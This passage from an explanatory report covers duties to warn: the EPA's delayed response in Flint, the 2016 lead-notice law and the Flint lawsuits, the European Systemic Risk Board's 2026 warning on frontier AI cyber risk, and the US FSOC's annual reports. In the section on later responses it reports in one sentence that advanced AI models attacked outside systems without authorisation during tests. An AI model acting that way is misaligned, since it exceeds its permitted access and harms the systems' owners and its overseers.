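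The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards for drinking water, but nearly every state, including Michigan, enforces them under the agency's supervision. Flint residents soon began complaining to the EPA about the water's colour and smell. In February 2015, the EPA's regional office received the city's first official lead result, 6 parts per billion. A system of that size must treat its water against corrosion if the result is above 5 parts per billion, and the state said Flint was doing so. In April the state admitted Flint was not, but argued that the city had up to five years to get its treatment right.

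By June the regional office also knew of at least four homes with more than 15 parts per billion of lead in their water. On 24 June, one of its managers described major public health concerns in an interim report. The mayor told residents on 9 July that the water was safe to drink.

Section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act lets the EPA issue emergency orders when contamination may seriously endanger health and state and local authorities have not protected people. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Drinking Water Contamination in Flint, Michigan* (2016) found that both conditions were met by June 2015. The regional office thought it could not act because the state was already acting, although EPA guidance since 1991 had been to step in if a state's response was too weak or too slow. Flint went back to Detroit's water in October 2015. The EPA issued its emergency order on 21 January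 2016, about seven months after it could have.

Gina McCarthy, then head of the EPA, told Congress she regretted "missed opportunities" but said Michigan's environment department had shut her staff out, according to Government Executive's *IG Faults EPA for Not Intervening Seven Months Sooner* (2016). Her explanation is fair for February, when the state gave the EPA false information, but much weaker for the months after April, because the state had by then admitted the truth. But under section 1431 the EPA "may" act and is not required to, so an office unsure of its authority could keep waiting.

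### The duty Congress added

In December 2016, Congress passed the Water Infrastructure Improvements for the Nation Act, which added a duty to warn about lead to section 300g-3 of title 42 of the U.S. Code. The duty begins when a utility exceeds the "lead action level", which the EPA sets by regulation. The level was 15 parts per billion in June 2024, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Should Better Prepare to Implement Public Notification Requirements* (2024). The EPA considers no amount of lead in drinking water safe, even below the action level.

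The utility must warn its customers as soon as practicable, and no later than 24 hours after it learns that it has exceeded the level. It must notify the state and the EPA by the same deadline. If neither the utility nor the state has warned the public, the EPA must do so within 24 hours of being notified.

Congress also covered cases like Flint, where evidence about particular homes came from outside the official tests. If EPA staff or an outside researcher produces sound data showing that a household's water is above the level, the EPA must forward the data to the utility and the state. The utility must then tell the household. The EPA sets the deadlines for both steps. If the utility does not tell the household, the EPA must consult the state's governor before it can do so itself.

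The table gives the latest time for each step, assuming that the utility notifies the EPA at the last permitted moment.

| Hour | Whole water system | Single household |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Utility learns that it is over the level | EPA learns that the utility has not told the household |
| 24 | Utility must have warned customers, the state and the EPA | EPA must have begun consulting the governor |
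| 48 | EPA must have warned the public if nobody else has | Consultation ends; without an agreed plan, the EPA must tell the household |
| 72 | | Governor's time to tell the household runs out, and the EPA must do it |

The EPA's head may delegate the consultation only to someone in the Office of Water at headquarters. This keeps the decision away from regional offices, one of which waited until September 2015 to brief headquarters' enforcement staff about Flint.

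Under the statute, a utility that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day. The section sets no penalty for the EPA if it fails to issue a warning.

The 2016 Act also changed when the utility's 24 hours begin. Under the older rule for urgent notices, they began when the violation occurred, but now they begin when the utility learns of it. This is fairer, since a utility cannot warn of a result it has not seen, but it also gives the utility more time if its laboratory is slow.

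The 24-hour deadline applies only to an exceedance with the potential for "serious adverse effects on human health as a result of short-term exposure", so it could not work until the EPA decided which exceedances of the lead level qualified. In January 2021 the EPA decided that all of them did. It then postponed the rule for further review and gave utilities until 16 October 2024 to comply, nearly eight years after Congress had acted. Until then, utilities had up to 60 days after the end of a monitoring period to tell the public.

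### Ten samples

The test concerns a utility's samples as a group, and no single home can trigger it in a sample of ten or more. Suppose that a town tests ten homes and finds these concentrations of lead, in parts per billion:

2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 90

With the ten results ordered from lowest to highest, the ninth is the 90th percentile. Here it is 12, below the level of 15, so the utility does not have to send a 24-hour notice. The tenth home has six times the permitted concentration, but the outcome would be the same at sixty times. If the ninth home had 16 instead of 12, two of the ten homes would be above 15, and the utility would have to warn the whole town.

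A utility in that position could get back below the level without removing any lead. It could stop testing the home with the result of 16 and test one with no lead pipes instead. Or it could keep all ten results and add ten low ones from newer houses. Two high results out of 20 are exactly 10%, and the level is exceeded only when more than 10% are high. The utility could also run the tap before sampling to flush out water that has been standing in the pipes.

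All these measurements would be accurate, which makes the manipulation harder to detect than a forged result. Some of it may not be deliberate, since an official might choose homes because their owners are easy to reach. According to the summary of a related lawsuit in Midpage's *Walters v. Flint*, internal EPA communications indicated that Flint flushed taps before sampling and excluded samples with high lead, and that this understated residents' exposure.

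A numerical trigger therefore also needs strict rules about where and how to measure. The EPA's 2021 revisions changed several sampling procedures and required utilities to test the water at schools and childcare programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Addressing Lead in Drinking Water*.

The 2016 duty might not have helped most people in Flint in June 2015. The official result the EPA received in February was 6, well below 15, so the duty would not have required a warning to the whole city. The separate rule for households could have reached the four homes with high results, but not their neighbours, who drank water from the same system. The EPA would still have needed to use its emergency power to reach them.

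### Whether the EPA can meet its own deadline

In November 2022, the inspector general's office began auditing whether the EPA was preparing for the new notices. By August 2023, more than half of the preparation time had passed, and the agency had no plan, milestones or guidance for utilities. The audit also found that 498 water systems, serving about 2.3 million people, had exceeded the lead level between January 2021 and March 2023.

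That is about 19 systems a month, which seems few enough for a federal agency to handle, but the EPA may have difficulty finding out about them in time. Its 24 hours begin only when somebody notifies it, and a utility that hides a bad result from its customers may hide it from the EPA too. The agency would then have to rely on state data, which arrive slowly. For a monitoring period that ends on 30 June, the utility must send its results to the state by 10 July. But the state has 90 days after the end of the quarter to enter them in the EPA's database, so the agency might not see them until 28 September.

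In December 2023, the EPA proposed cutting the 90 days to 15, or to 24 hours when a state receives a lead notice, with compliance from 2027. The EPA Office of Inspector General thought 2027 was too long to wait and told the agency to find a way to get the data as soon as the states had them. The EPA agreed, issued a template for the notices in April 2024, and planned to test its procedures on a range of utilities that summer.

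The audit came out four months before the 24-hour notices became compulsory, so it could not measure whether utilities would send them on time. It is, however, good evidence that the agency prepared late.

### *Burgess v. United States*

In April 2017, 1,704 people sued the federal government over Flint, seeking $722.4 million. They claimed that the EPA had negligently failed to use its emergency power sooner, help the state and city comply with the law, investigate promptly or warn the public. The court later combined the case with others, for a total of 7,535 plaintiffs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Burgess v. United States*.

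The government argued that it was immune under the discretionary function exception, which protects officials' policy judgements. In April 2019, Judge Linda Parker rejected this argument and let the case proceed, without deciding whether the EPA had been negligent (Associated Press, *Judge says US government can be sued for Flint water crisis*). That September, she refused to let the government appeal immediately.

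The government repeated the argument after both sides had gathered more evidence, and Parker rejected it again in January 2025. Her ruling, *In re FTCA Flint Water Cases*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, distinguishes among the EPA's failures.

Under section 1414 of the Act, once the EPA finds that a utility is breaking the rules, it must notify the utility and the state and offer help. If the state has not begun appropriate enforcement after 30 days, the EPA must issue an order or sue. In 2019 Parker had thought that this left the agency some discretion, but she now agreed with Judge Judith Levy, who had ruled in a parallel case in 2020 that it did not. The EPA could use its judgement to decide whether Flint was breaking the rules, but once it knew that Flint was, it had to respond. There was evidence that it had known by April 2015. Parker accepted that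 the emergency power left the EPA a choice, but held that the choice depended on scientific and professional judgement, which the exception does not protect.

The residents' claim about warnings was harder to make because they could not point to any law that required the EPA itself to warn them. The regulations gave that job to utilities. Parker held that the agency was therefore free to decide whether to answer residents' complaints, but that once it answered, it could not mislead them about the danger. Silence can therefore be legally safer than a careless statement for an agency with no duty to warn, as it might have been for De Bernardinis in L'Aquila.

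An agency with no duty to warn can avoid liability even after a long delay. In an earlier case, *Lockett v. United States*, the EPA let toxic industrial chemicals contaminate a neighbourhood for more than five years before it warned residents, and their lawsuit failed because of the same exception, Barritt (2024) writes.

The 2016 Act gives residents the legal rule that the Flint plaintiffs lacked. If someone notifies the EPA that a city has exceeded the lead level and nobody has warned the public, the agency must issue a warning. The discretionary function exception does not cover breaches of mandatory rules, so the government would find it much harder to claim immunity. Residents would still have to prove that the late warning harmed them.

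The Flint litigation continued after Parker's second ruling. In September 2025, the government lost a third attempt to have the combined cases dismissed. It had argued that it was not the city's main regulator and had not caused the contamination, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Loses Third Bid to Escape Liability for Flint Water Crisis* (2025). In December, the court allowed several claims from after 2018, because residents could not have known of the EPA's role until an inspector general's report that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Can’t Shake Most Negligence Claims Over Flint Water Crisis* (2025). An audit that carries no penalty may therefore still give victims the evidence they need to sue.

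In January 2026, a judge refused to dismiss children's test claims, rejecting the argument that they were really misrepresentation claims, from which the government is immune (Mealey's, *Judge Rebuffs Government’s Bid To Dismiss Flint Lead Contamination Lawsuit*, 2026). A trial of test claims over the EPA's role ended in March, and in May the two sides were still disputing the facts in written submissions (Dorsey, *EPA, Flint Plaintiffs Clash Over Facts After Bellwether Trial*, 2026). In April, a judge allowed the government to ask a federal appeal court to review the rulings on immunity (Mealey's, *Judge Says Government May Appeal Rulings In Flint Water FTCA Lawsuit*, 2026). Nine years after suing, the residents could still lose on immunity, which Parker first ruled on in 2019.

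US residents may have no constitutional right to a warning where no statute requires one. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over lead in the water of Jackson, Mississippi. The court found no constitutional "right to truthful information from officials during a public health crisis", according to Mother Jones' *You don't have a right to safe drinking water, US court rules* (2026). State health officials had found high lead levels there in 2015 and did not tell residents for six months. The residents also alleged that the city had made matters worse by telling them to boil their water, which kills some bacteria but concentrates lead. Under the 2016 Act, a lead notice must state that people need another source of water.

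## The European Systemic Risk Board and its 2026 warning on frontier AI

In June 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the European Union's financial system as a whole, adopted a warning about frontier AI, concluding that the newest models could help attackers disrupt many banks at once. A 2010 EU regulation gives the Board a legal duty to warn, but lets it decide which risks are serious enough. The regulation has no numerical limit or 24-hour deadline like those in the American lead rule, and nobody has to reply to the Board's warnings.

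### Thirty-seven votes

The Board began work in January 2011, after the global financial crisis had shown that no authority was responsible for systemic risk across the EU. Most of its 37 voting members are governors of national central banks. The others come from the European Central Bank (ECB), the European Commission, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities and the Board's advisory committees. The president of the ECB chairs the Board.

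*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (European Parliament and Council, 2010) protects these members from political pressure better than section 313 protects American weather forecasters. It bars the members from taking instructions from any government or private body and from holding a post in the financial industry or a national government.

Most members of the European Systemic Risk Board run institutions that the Board may need to warn. This helps because the people who can act on a warning hear the evidence for it first, but it also means that a central bank governor may have to vote on a warning about his own country. The Board decides by majority, so he cannot block the warning alone, but several governors with similar housing markets or banks might all prefer to wait.

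### The duty in Article 16

Under Article 16, the Board "shall provide warnings" when significant risks to financial stability "are identified", and it may add recommendations where appropriate. These are risks that could disrupt the financial system badly enough to seriously harm the wider economy.

This duty begins only when the Board itself judges a risk to be significant. A warning needs a majority of the voting members present, so the duty never begins if most of them think the risk is not significant. The regulation sets no deadline for issuing a warning once the Board has identified a risk, and no penalty for failing to issue one.

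The regulation names the EU, its member states, financial supervisors and the authorities that deal with failing banks as addressees of warnings. Every body on the list is public, though the regulation doesn't describe the list as complete. The Board must also send each warning to the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, where national ministers meet. Under a separate provision, if the Board determines that an emergency may arise, its task is to send the Council a confidential warning so that ministers can consider whether to declare an emergency.

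Publishing a warning requires a further decision, by two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 37 members vote, 19 can adopt a warning but 25 must agree to publish it, so 13 can block publication even if the other 24 want it. Before publishing, the Board must inform the addressees and tell the Council early enough for it to react. The addressees may publish a reply, which helps protect a government that thinks the Board has misread its economy.

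Secrecy makes the duty to warn hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot tell a confidential warning from no warning. The ESRB's *Recommendations*, a page on the Board's website, says that disclosure can encourage recipients to comply.

### Act or explain, and the Danish alternative

The Board's recommendations, unlike its warnings, come with a duty to respond. Each recommendation must include a timetable. The recipient must tell the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the Board what it has done, and must justify any inaction.

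If the Board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the recipient, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant supervisory authorities. When the recommendation is public, the Parliament may also invite the Board's chair to present the finding, and the recipient may ask to take part in the discussion. The regulation provides no fine and no power to impose the measure, so the Board relies on officials' reluctance to defend a weak justification in front of politicians. Britain's financial-stability committee, by contrast, can issue binding directions.

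The Board's tasks include monitoring what happens after a warning, but the recipient does not have to send it a report. It makes sense to treat warnings differently from recommendations in this respect, because a recommendation proposes an action that the Board can check, while a warning may only describe a danger. Even so, the law could reasonably require a recipient to state whether it accepts the warning and what it plans to do.

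Denmark has such a rule. Its Systemic Risk Council, a national body with a similar purpose, uses three grades of statement.

| Statement | Publication | Duty of the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU warning | If two-thirds of the votes cast favour it | None |
| EU recommendation | If two-thirds of the votes cast favour it | Report on action taken and justify any inaction |
| Danish observation | Always | None |
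| Danish warning | Normally, unless there is a reason for secrecy | Report within three months |
| Danish recommendation | Normally, unless there is a reason for secrecy | Act, or explain within three months |

In Denmark, the Council issues an observation when risks may build up and need watching, and a warning when there are clear indications that they are building up. The recipient of a warning must respond with a report that addresses it and states whether it has led to any new assessment or measure. The Council can demand the report sooner in special cases. It must judge whether the response is adequate. If a recipient rejects a public recommendation, the Council must publish its assessment of how the rejection may affect the risks.

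The observation gives Denmark the kind of mild early alert that the World Health Organization's members rejected in 2024. The duty to report on a warning is a light burden, since the recipient must produce a document but can choose its own policy. The duty would be less useful for warnings to the general public, which the Danish rules also allow, because no particular body would have to answer.

Danish ministries have a formal role that national governments lack on the European Board. Any statement directed at the government must include a statement from the ministries' representatives. Readers therefore see both views together, but officials may soften a warning if they know a ministry's rebuttal will appear beside it.

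### The colour code

Article 16 also requires the Board to develop a colour code for levels of risk and to use it in its warnings where appropriate. The Board now uses yellow for systemic risk, orange for elevated systemic risk and red for severe systemic risk.

The colours have not become a clear trigger for warnings. *Building on a decade of success* (2024), the ESRB's review of its first 14 years, asks under what conditions a risk should move up or down, whether the levels are relative or absolute, and whether the red level should normally be empty, all of which the Board had left undefined.

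The review also found that the ratings rarely changed between early 2018 and mid-2024. It compared them with the colour code for terrorist threats that the United States used from 2002 to 2011, which changed nearly twice as often and was at red for only a month. Financial conditions tend to change slowly, but the review suggests members may also worry too much about missing a danger. The blame rule described earlier would produce the same result, since lowering a rating just before a crisis would attract far more criticism than leaving it at orange.

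In the review's ideal system, anyone could predict from a change in the Board's indicators whether a warning would follow. The existing colours do not allow this. An "elevated" systemic risk sounds much like a "significant" one, the legal condition for a warning. Yet the Board had issued warnings on only four occasions by the end of 2024, even though risks had stayed at orange or red for long periods.

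### Whether anyone acted on earlier warnings

On three of those occasions, the Board warned countries about vulnerabilities in their housing markets. It warned eight countries in September 2016, five in June 2019 and five in December 2021. The 2016 group included Austria, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and the 2019 group included Germany and France.

All 18 countries tightened their rules after being warned, mostly by making banks hold more capital against losses or by limiting what people could borrow. The Board later judged that eight of them (44%) had done enough. It sent recommendations to eight of the other ten and planned to reassess the remaining two, Bulgaria and Croatia, in early 2025.

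These figures come from the Board itself, and all four people who wrote its review were voting members. The figures do not show how many countries would have tightened their rules without a warning. A government that receives a warning about its housing market probably already has a visible problem and some officials who want to deal with it. A better test would compare these countries with others that had similar housing markets and narrowly avoided a warning.

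A warning or recommendation may help officials who already want to act. According to the review, national authorities facing political obstacles may welcome one. For instance, a central bank that wants to limit mortgages can tell an unwilling minister that the request comes from Europe. The Board's request would then have a real effect, even though the central bank had identified the danger on its own.

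The fourth occasion was in September 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the Board issued a general warning telling the EU and its financial supervisors to prepare for unlikely but very damaging events. Some of the dangers did not materialise, and the warning's effect is difficult to quantify, according to the review. Unlike a tornado warning, it named no single event or period, so nobody can count it as a hit or a false alarm.

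The Board says it has found only one jurisdiction non-compliant with a recommendation, in a case about the cash that firms need when they must suddenly post more collateral. It has graded the responses to 24 of its 30 recommendations. It graded 61% of these responses fully compliant, 16% largely compliant and 3% partially compliant. The other 20% came from recipients that took no action but gave an explanation the Board accepted.

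So the claim of a single failure can be true even with inaction in one case out of five. Some of the explanations for inaction may have been excellent, since a country with no large investment funds has little reason to adopt new rules for them. But the Board judges the explanations, and many of the people who receive them are colleagues of the people who wrote them. The percentages also give more weight to recommendations with many recipients, because each recipient's grade counts separately and one recommendation can have up to 90.

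### How cyber risk became "severe"

In March 2026, the Board rated systemic cyber risk as "elevated". In June it raised the rating to "severe", according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the press release that accompanied its warning. By then, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos and OpenAI had announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, both unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

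The Board explained its reasoning in a longer note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), which begins with the time defenders normally have. A researcher who finds a serious software flaw usually tells the maker privately, and the maker often has up to 90 days to prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. Attackers have then needed days or weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack, and banks have used that time to test and install the patch.

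The new models can reportedly shorten this work to hours. They can also examine a patch to identify the flaw it repairs, so every patch helps attackers break into banks that have not yet installed it.

A bank that installs a patch without testing it may break its own systems. The note gives the example of the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which by some estimates cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. If the bank tests the patch first, it remains exposed in the meantime. When models find many serious flaws at once, its staff may also have to postpone fixing some. Attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious one.

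These risks concern a financial-stability body because banks often use the same software, cloud companies and security services, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. An attack could also stop a payment or settlement system that has no ready substitute. Customers who see repeated failures might move their money elsewhere, which could turn a technical problem into a financial crisis.

### The evidence

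The note's clearest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploration to complete control. The attack would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about 11 steps (34%) on average. The latest models could complete all 32 with the same computing budget.

This is good evidence that the models had improved quickly, but weaker evidence of the danger to a bank. The test used a simulated company network, and a bank may have defences and staff that the simulation lacked. The note states that there are "limited data on the real-world application" of these models, though it describes the available evidence as consistent. The warning omits this caveat and states that the models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems.

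The note also describes three hypothetical scenarios, ranging from thefts at small banks and cryptocurrency firms to disruption of the whole financial system. It gives no probabilities for them, so nobody can apply the cost-loss rule directly, but even a small chance of the payment system collapsing would probably justify the cost of faster patching.

The Board's best measurements came from an AI institute that had no duty to warn anyone but chose to publish them in May. If the institute had kept them confidential, the Board would have had to rely more on what the companies chose to announce about their own products.

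### What the Board asked for

The Board adopted the warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. It may have used some of those 12 days to give the Council the required notice. The warning names no weak bank or unrepaired flaw, so publishing it carried little risk of starting a bank run or helping an attacker.

The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) defines "frontier AI models" as advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect attack or defence in cyberspace. This is narrower than the usual definition because the Board was concerned only with cyber risk. It expected the models to help defenders more in the longer run but attackers more in the short to medium term, because attackers don't have to test their changes or follow regulations as defenders do.

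The requests are broad:

- Supervisors should give this danger appropriate priority and make sure that banks' boards are committed to dealing with it.
- Operators of payment systems and other financial infrastructure should review their defences thoroughly.
- Authorities and financial firms should cooperate, since a small bank with weak defences could endanger the rest.
- The EU needs timely access to new models, so that its institutions can look for their own flaws.

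The Board also promised to reassess the danger every quarter. It set no deadline for anyone else and named no particular addressee, describing the text as "a warning of a general nature". No authority can therefore breach it, and it is unclear who would use the right of reply.

A recommendation would have obliged its recipients to act or explain why they had not. It requires a two-thirds majority, but so does publishing a warning, so the voting rule alone does not explain why the Board chose the weaker instrument. The Board probably chose a warning because it did not know what to recommend. A recommendation needs a remedy as well as a timetable, and by the Board's own account there was no fully effective way to reduce the risk. The Board could issue a warning without a remedy and still make a recommendation later, as it did for eight of the countries whose housing markets it had warned about.

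It is harder to tell whether the warning was late, because the regulation supports two readings of "significant" risk. If an "elevated" risk counts as significant, the duty to warn may have begun by March. If only a "severe" risk counts, the duty began in the same month that the Board adopted its warning.

### What happened next

On the day the Board published its warning, the ECB published a letter to the heads of the large banks it supervises. The banks had to assess the threat without delay and submit an action plan by 31 October, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site. The ECB told them to protect systems connected to the internet first, repair known flaws faster and replace ageing technology, as Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026) reported. The ECB also postponed an annual IT questionnaire from September to February, which gave the banks'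 staff more time for this work.

The ECB's letter set banks a deadline and required them to reply, which the Board's warning did not. The ECB could do this because it supervises these banks directly. The letter was not a response to the warning, since the text the Board adopted in June already cites the ECB's request. The two bodies share a president and had evidently coordinated. A body with weak powers can achieve more when its members have strong ones, but this makes it hard to tell what the warning itself added.

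The other early responses came mostly from bodies that also have seats on the Board. The Central Bank of Cyprus said it expected financial institutions to take all necessary measures. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities endorsed the warning in July. They later issued a joint statement citing the warning and calling for stronger controls and more consistent supervision, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). They had taken part in the Board's work, so their agreement is weak evidence that the warning persuaded anyone.

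On 31 August, Andrew Bailey made a similar judgement as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks across borders for the G20 group of large economies. He called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that by then advanced models had attacked outside systems without authorisation during tests at several AI companies and at the British institute. Those incidents supported the European warning's assessment of what the models could do, although none was a criminal attack on a bank.

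At its meeting on 26 November, the Board named cyber risk the most important systemic threat to the EU's financial system, according to zougla.gr's *Στο «κόκκινο» οι κυβερνοεπιθέσεις, η «φούσκα» της AI και το δημόσιο χρέος*. It also raised its rating of government debt risk and lowered those of economic and credit risks. newmoney's *ESRB* reports that the Board was concerned that faster patching can frequently interrupt banking services. It asked banks to spend more on security without endangering those services. It also wanted them to prepare for AI models whose mathematical ability might weaken the encryption that banks rely on.

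Four days later, Christine Lagarde, who chairs the Board as president of the ECB, appeared before the European Parliament. The regulation requires such a hearing at least once a year, and it is the main way politicians can hold the Board to account. Lagarde announced that the Board would try out a stress test of the whole financial system in 2027, according to Alto Adige's *Lagarde, nel 2027 stress test non solo su banche*. The 2024 review had proposed such tests, which estimate how losses at one type of institution would spread to others.

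The European Banking Authority's autumn report found that banks have begun to use frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own systems (Cyprus Mail, *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns*, 2026). The number of attacks will be a poor measure of whether the warning worked. The governor of Cyprus's central bank counted about 800 political attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure worldwide in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Attacks were therefore rising before the models that alarmed the Board appeared, so the models may not be the cause of any further increase. If no crisis comes, the banks' preparations may be the reason.

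### Companies outside the Board's reach

The Board wanted AI companies and software makers to take part in a coordinated response, but it could only ask. The "act or explain" rule applies only to the public bodies listed in the regulation, so even a formal recommendation would not have obliged Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything.

The Board's right to information has the same limit. It can request data from financial supervisors, central banks, statistical offices and, if necessary, governments. Supervisors can examine banks, but nothing in the regulation entitles the Board to an AI company's test results or to notice of a new model before its release. The Board therefore has no power to obtain some of the most useful evidence about the risk from frontier AI, even though it has a duty to identify systemic risks.

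It could not secure access to the models for European banks either. A European authority could order a bank to find its flaws faster, but it could not make an American company supply the best tool for that work. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the note names France's Mistral as the only prominent one based in the EU. American institutions received the new cyber models first. Some European ones gained access later, but by July Anthropic had suspended its latest models for all customers, citing American export controls.

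The note points to the EU's AI Act as a possible way to reach these companies. The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and imposes further duties on those whose models pose a systemic risk. The European Commission enforces those duties, so the Board would still have to persuade the Commission to act.

Software makers present a similar difficulty, because banks depend on them to write patches. In December 2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. An EU law on the security of digital products will place duties on manufacturers, but it will not apply in full until December 2027, nearly 18 months after the Board published its warning.

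## US and UK financial-stability committees: compulsory reports, signed statements and directions

The United States and Britain each have a committee that looks for dangers to the whole financial system, as the European Board does. American law requires a yearly report to Congress and a signed statement from every voting member on whether enough is being done. The British committee can order two financial regulators to act. Each committee wrote about a weakness that later contributed to a crisis.

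### A yearly report to Congress

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. The other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal regulators, including the Federal Reserve, and an insurance expert whom the President appoints.

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 5322* (2023) requires the Council to monitor financial markets for potential threats and to report to Congress every year on, among other things, "potential emerging threats to the financial stability of the United States". The chair must then testify about the report before a committee of each house.

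The American Council must publish a report every year, whereas the European Board can avoid issuing a warning by deciding that no risk is significant. The drawback of an annual duty is that the report's timing does not depend on market conditions, and recent reports have come out each December. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Council to meet at least quarterly, but the reporting duty sets no deadline for telling Congress about a threat that appears in January.

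The Council is not a regulator, and nobody has to follow the recommendations in its report. Under a separate procedure, it can recommend stricter rules on a financial activity, and the regulator concerned must then adopt those rules or similar ones, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. The Council used this power only once between 2012 and 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress.

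The recommendation came in 2012 and concerned money market funds, which many investors treat almost like bank accounts. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission reportedly asked for it because most of her fellow commissioners would not vote for reform, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). The Commission later changed its rules. The procedure helped an official who already wanted to act, as some of the European Board's housing warnings did.

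### The signed statements

When the Council submits its report, each voting member must also sign a statement to Congress. In it, the member must either declare that public bodies and private firms are already taking "all reasonable steps" to keep the financial system stable, or say what further action is needed.

The rule is meant to prevent officials from using a committee to avoid personal responsibility. But the first option exposes a member to severe blame if a crisis follows, while the second carries almost no risk, because somebody could always do more.

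In the first *Member Statement*, Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues (2011) all chose the second option. They called for action on the issues in the report, better monitoring by the Council, continued implementation of existing laws, and use of the agencies' powers to make firms manage risk soundly. FSOC's *Member Statement* (2012) repeated this text. The versions in FSOC's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), *2024 Annual Report* (2024) and *2025 Annual Report* (2025) are identical to one another and differ from the original by only a few words.

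In those five years, every member who signed told Congress that more was needed, and none used the statement to disagree with the others. The wording would be true in almost any year. The 2025 version has nine names for ten voting seats, with the insurance expert's missing, probably because the seat was vacant.

Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, came closest to making a personal statement, in 2022. He wrote separately to urge attention to the payment system and cloud computing providers, according to the consultancy FedFin (2022). But he also signed the common statement, and the members approved the report unanimously, as Reg Report's *FSOC makes six recommendations in annual report* (2022) noted.

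Members have dissented openly over a different power. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, the Council can place a large financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. It did this to four companies in 2013 and 2014, but none of them was still under that supervision by the end of 2018, one because of a court ruling. Some of these votes were not unanimous, and some members published dissents, so members were evidently willing to disagree when a vote affected a particular company. A rule requiring each member to describe the greatest danger among the firms they supervise might produce more informative statements than a rule they can all satisfy with the same paragraph.

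### The Office of Financial Research

The same Act created the Office of Financial Research, which collects data and studies risks for the Council. The Office can subpoena data from a financial company if its director finds in writing that it needs the data and has coordinated with the company's regulator. The European Board has no comparable power over companies.

The director of the Office of Financial Research (OFR) must testify to Congress every year on threats to financial stability. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 5343* bars any officer or agency from requiring the director to submit this testimony for approval, comment or review beforehand. The director must state that the views are the director's own and do not necessarily represent the President's. *Testimony of OFR Director Richard Berner* (Berner, 2017) opens with this disclaimer.

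This protection matters because the Office is part of the Treasury, whose Secretary also chairs the Council. A director who thinks the Council has overlooked a danger can tell Congress so without asking the Secretary. Most of the regulators on the Council have a similar protection under 12 U.S.C. § 250.

The rule protects the director's testimony, but the Act does not limit the President's reasons for dismissing the director before the six-year term ends. No director has completed a term, and there has been no permanent director since 2022.

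Congress has also rarely asked to hear the independent testimony that the law guarantees it. The Congressional Research Service found four such hearings between 2011 and 2024, when yearly appearances before both committees would have meant 28. It found 17 hearings on the Council over the same period. The latest testimony listed on the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Testimony* page is from September 2019.

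### The 2022 report and the bank failures of 2023

The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from close to zero at the start of 2022 to between 3.75% and 4% by November. When rates rise, older bonds lose value. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 once similar new bonds pay 4%. A bank that keeps the bond for ten years gets its $100 back, but one that must sell it immediately to repay depositors loses about $20.

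FSOC approved its report on 16 December 2022. In it, FSOC recommended that banks and their supervisors check whether banks had enough capital, taking into account unrealised losses on bonds, and devoted a separate box to interest rate risk. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023 and First Republic in May, with interest rate risk a major cause. These were three of the four largest bank failures in American history.

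The Council had therefore identified the right danger about three months in advance. But its report did not list interest rate risk separately among its 14 vulnerabilities, which ranged from digital assets to climate change. The report also emphasised that banks had much more capital and cash than before 2008. In January 2023 the Office of Financial Research called the banking sector "well capitalized", according to Reg Report's *Systemic risk to financial system rose in 2022 in wake of inflation* (2023). The Office used capital ratios that largely ignored unrealised losses on bonds, so its description could be accurate without reflecting the problem.

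The Congressional Research Service says the annual reports are arguably a way for officials to protect themselves if something goes wrong. It adds, "By identifying every potential threat, nothing is prioritized." The blame rule would produce the same kind of report, because officials would be far more embarrassed by leaving out a danger that later causes a crisis than by including 13 that do not.

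A lack of legal power does not explain the failure either. The heads of the main federal bank regulators sit on the Council and had approved the report. The Federal Reserve had made interest rate risk a priority for 2023, while calling banks financially sound, according to American Banker's *Interest rate risk, Treasury liquidity top Fed's supervisory priorities for 2023*. Regulators took no public action before the failures, but bank supervisors do much of their work in private. The Federal Reserve's review later found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. Supervisors had warned the bank many times but had not made it fix the problems.

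GAO found that the Council had no systematic way to review whether its activities worked. The Weather Service's scores have serious flaws, but critics can at least examine them.

### Britain's power to direct

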